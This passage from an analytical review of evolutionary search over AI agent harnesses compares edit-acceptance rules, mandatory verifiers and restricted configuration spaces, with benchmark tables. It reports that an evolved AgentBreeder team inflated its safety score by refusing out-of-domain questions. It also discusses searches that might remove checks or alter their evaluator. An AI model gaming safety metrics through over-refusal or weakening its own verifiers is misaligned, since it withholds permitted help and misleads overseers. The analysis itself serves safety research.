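fⱼ(D) is the design's score on objective j, zⱼ is the best score that any design has reached on it, and λⱼ is its weight. The formula therefore looks only at the objective on which the design falls furthest short. Suppose the best scores so far are 80 for functionality and 90 for security, and the weights are equal:

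| Invented design | Functionality | Security | Average | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 62 | 71 | 14 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 10 |

A search that maximised the average would keep A. B is better on g because A's security is 28 points below the best. The search uses several pairs of weights at once and keeps one harness for each, so a harness that is strong on security doesn't have to compete directly with one that is strong on functionality. At the end, it selects the harness whose weaker score is highest.

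Yu and colleagues compared this rule with others, using the same starting harness, tasks, token budget and settings. The last column is the share of tasks on which the code was both functional and secure.

| Rule for accepting an edit | Functional | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 66.7% | 56.7% | 46.7% |
| Functionality only | 73.3% | 60.0% | 56.7% |
| Hard limit | 70.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
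| Weighted sum | 70.0% | 73.3% | 70.0% |
| Largest weighted shortfall | 76.7% | 93.3% | 76.7% |

They think the hard limit did poorly because it doesn't reward further security once a design meets it. A stricter limit might have done better, so the table is evidence only against the limit tested.

The differences are also small in absolute terms. On the 30 tasks, all of which guided the search, the new rule beat the weighted sum by two tasks and the hard limit by five. The paper describes the figures as means over three runs, yet each is a whole number of tasks out of 30. That would rarely happen with means of three runs, so the figures may not reflect how much the runs varied. Yu and colleagues add that functionality and security often improved together on their benchmarks, which means there was less of a trade-off between them than the method allows for.

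A search can game a second objective as easily as the first. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) evolved teams of agents for both capability and safety, with a model judging how safely each team answered harmful requests. In a run on graduate-level science questions, one team scored 95.2% for safety, compared with 29.2% for a plain agent that reasons step by step. Both answered 31.2% of the science questions correctly, so the new team looked better overall. But it had learned to refuse questions outside its domain, and it scored 49.6% on a separate test of helpfulness, compared with 86.8% for the plain agent. When Rosser and Foerster also took helpfulness into account, the best team from that run matched the plain agent's helpfulness but scored only 49.2% for safety.

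Separate objectives are the wrong choice for a requirement that must not be traded away. A search with separate objectives keeps every design unless another is at least as good on all objectives and better on at least one. If a design with two coders and no verification has the highest score, the search will keep it and build on it, even if the final selection avoids it.

Yu and colleagues' argument applies to qualities that come in degrees, such as the share of faults a verifier catches. It does not apply to the presence of a locked verifier, which is either there or not and leaves nothing further to encourage once it is there. A developer can therefore reject every design that lacks the verifier and make the share of faults caught an objective. The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats limits on permitted changes and selection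 for trustworthiness as separate mechanisms.

### The case for unrestricted code

Every hard limit removes designs from the search, and some of them may be good. The ADAS paper by Hu and colleagues argues that a search over code can in theory reach any agent system, because a programming language can express any computation, whereas a narrower language may leave some systems out. It also notes that learned solutions have eventually replaced hand-designed ones in the history of machine learning. A mandatory verifier is hand-designed, so a learned solution might replace it too.

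The first point is about which designs the search space contains, but a search that tries a hundred designs may never find the best one in that space. The historical point is stronger, but it depends on a sound measure of success, so it gives no reason to let the search change the evaluator. It does support testing verifiers on planted faults instead of freezing their prompts.

The Darwin Gödel Machine provides a more specific objection. According to Sakana AI, some ancestors of the best design scored lower than their own parents, so a search that discarded every setback would have lost them. The search also performed worse without its growing archive of earlier agents.

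However, those agents scored badly without necessarily breaking a rule, and a hard constraint leaves a low-scoring design in the archive if it has all the required parts. The objection does apply when a good design can be reached only through a forbidden one. For example, a search might need to delete a poor reviewer in one edit before writing a better one in the next, but rejection blocks the first edit and so prevents the second.

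Developers can allow both changes in a single edit, or let the search build on incomplete designs while barring them from final selection. The second option lets the search explore more paths, but designs built on an incomplete one can inherit any exploit it contains.

A mandatory component may also be unnecessary or harmful for some tasks. Hu, Trager and colleagues compared a single agent with a team whose members review each other's answers:

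| Benchmark and model | Single agent | Peer review |
|---|---|---|
| BBEH (reasoning), Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.2% | 38.4% |
| WorkBench (office tasks), Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.1% | 32.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 56.4% | 41.2% |

A rule requiring peer review everywhere would have helped on the reasoning tasks and hurt on the other two. EvoMAS could change the size of its teams, and it used about 70% fewer agents than the published teams it started from. But it also created dedicated verifiers when the records of failed runs suggested they were needed. So a search that can remove agents doesn't always remove its checks.

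These accuracy figures, like those in the retail study, don't measure the benefit of withholding a wrong answer, so they aren't enough to decide whether to require a verifier. If the developer can state the requirement as a property of the output, as SEVerA does, the search can drop a reviewer that adds nothing.

### Comparisons of restricted and unrestricted search

EvoMAS also tests how much a search loses when it cannot write code. Its editing model fills in a configuration that lists the agents, gives each one a model, a prompt and tools, and sets which agents pass work to which. A fixed program then runs the team. The connections may not form a loop, so a configuration cannot include a reviewer that, like the Berkeley team's, sends work back to the coder.

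The table gives results with Qwen3-235B running the agents in every system.

| Benchmark | Single agent | ADAS | EvoMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBEH | 37.8% | 32.4% | 52.8% |
| WorkBench | 35.6% | 33.1% | 39.7% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 36.3% | 27.8% | 48.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 50.2% | 34.6% | 54.2% |

The restricted search and a single agent both did better than ADAS on all four benchmarks. ADAS can write a single agent as a program, so the language it writes designs in can't explain its worse results. Either the search failed to find good designs or this version of ADAS was weak.

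The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the restriction, because EvoMAS also evolves a new team for each task, remembers what worked on earlier tasks, and begins with a pool of published designs. On a smaller version of BBEH, starting with a good pool instead of an empty one raised the score by 15.6 points, about three-quarters the size of EvoMAS's 20.4-point lead over ADAS on the full benchmark.

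Configurations seem to be more reliable than generated code. On BBEH, 98.9% of EvoMAS's teams ran without a structural or runtime failure, compared with 71.5% of MAS-GPT's. But MAS-GPT is a model that writes a team's code in one attempt and doesn't improve it by search, so part of the gap may come from the lack of feedback.

AFlow and ADAS are an older pair that differ in the same way. They also use different search algorithms, so a difference in performance between them would not show what AFlow's fixed operators contributed.

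A restriction can also push a search towards better designs. When Kypriotis and colleagues started from a very simple cache rule, their first searches kept arriving at Mockingjay's method. After they banned that method in the prompt, the search found another that beat Mockingjay by 1.4% on one core. The search that started from Mockingjay itself improved on it by only 0.55%. Because the starting designs differed, the ban may not account for the whole difference.

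None of these comparisons changes only the set of designs that the search can produce. Yu and colleagues come closest to a controlled test, but they varied the rule for accepting edits, not the search space. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent test for a locked verifier.
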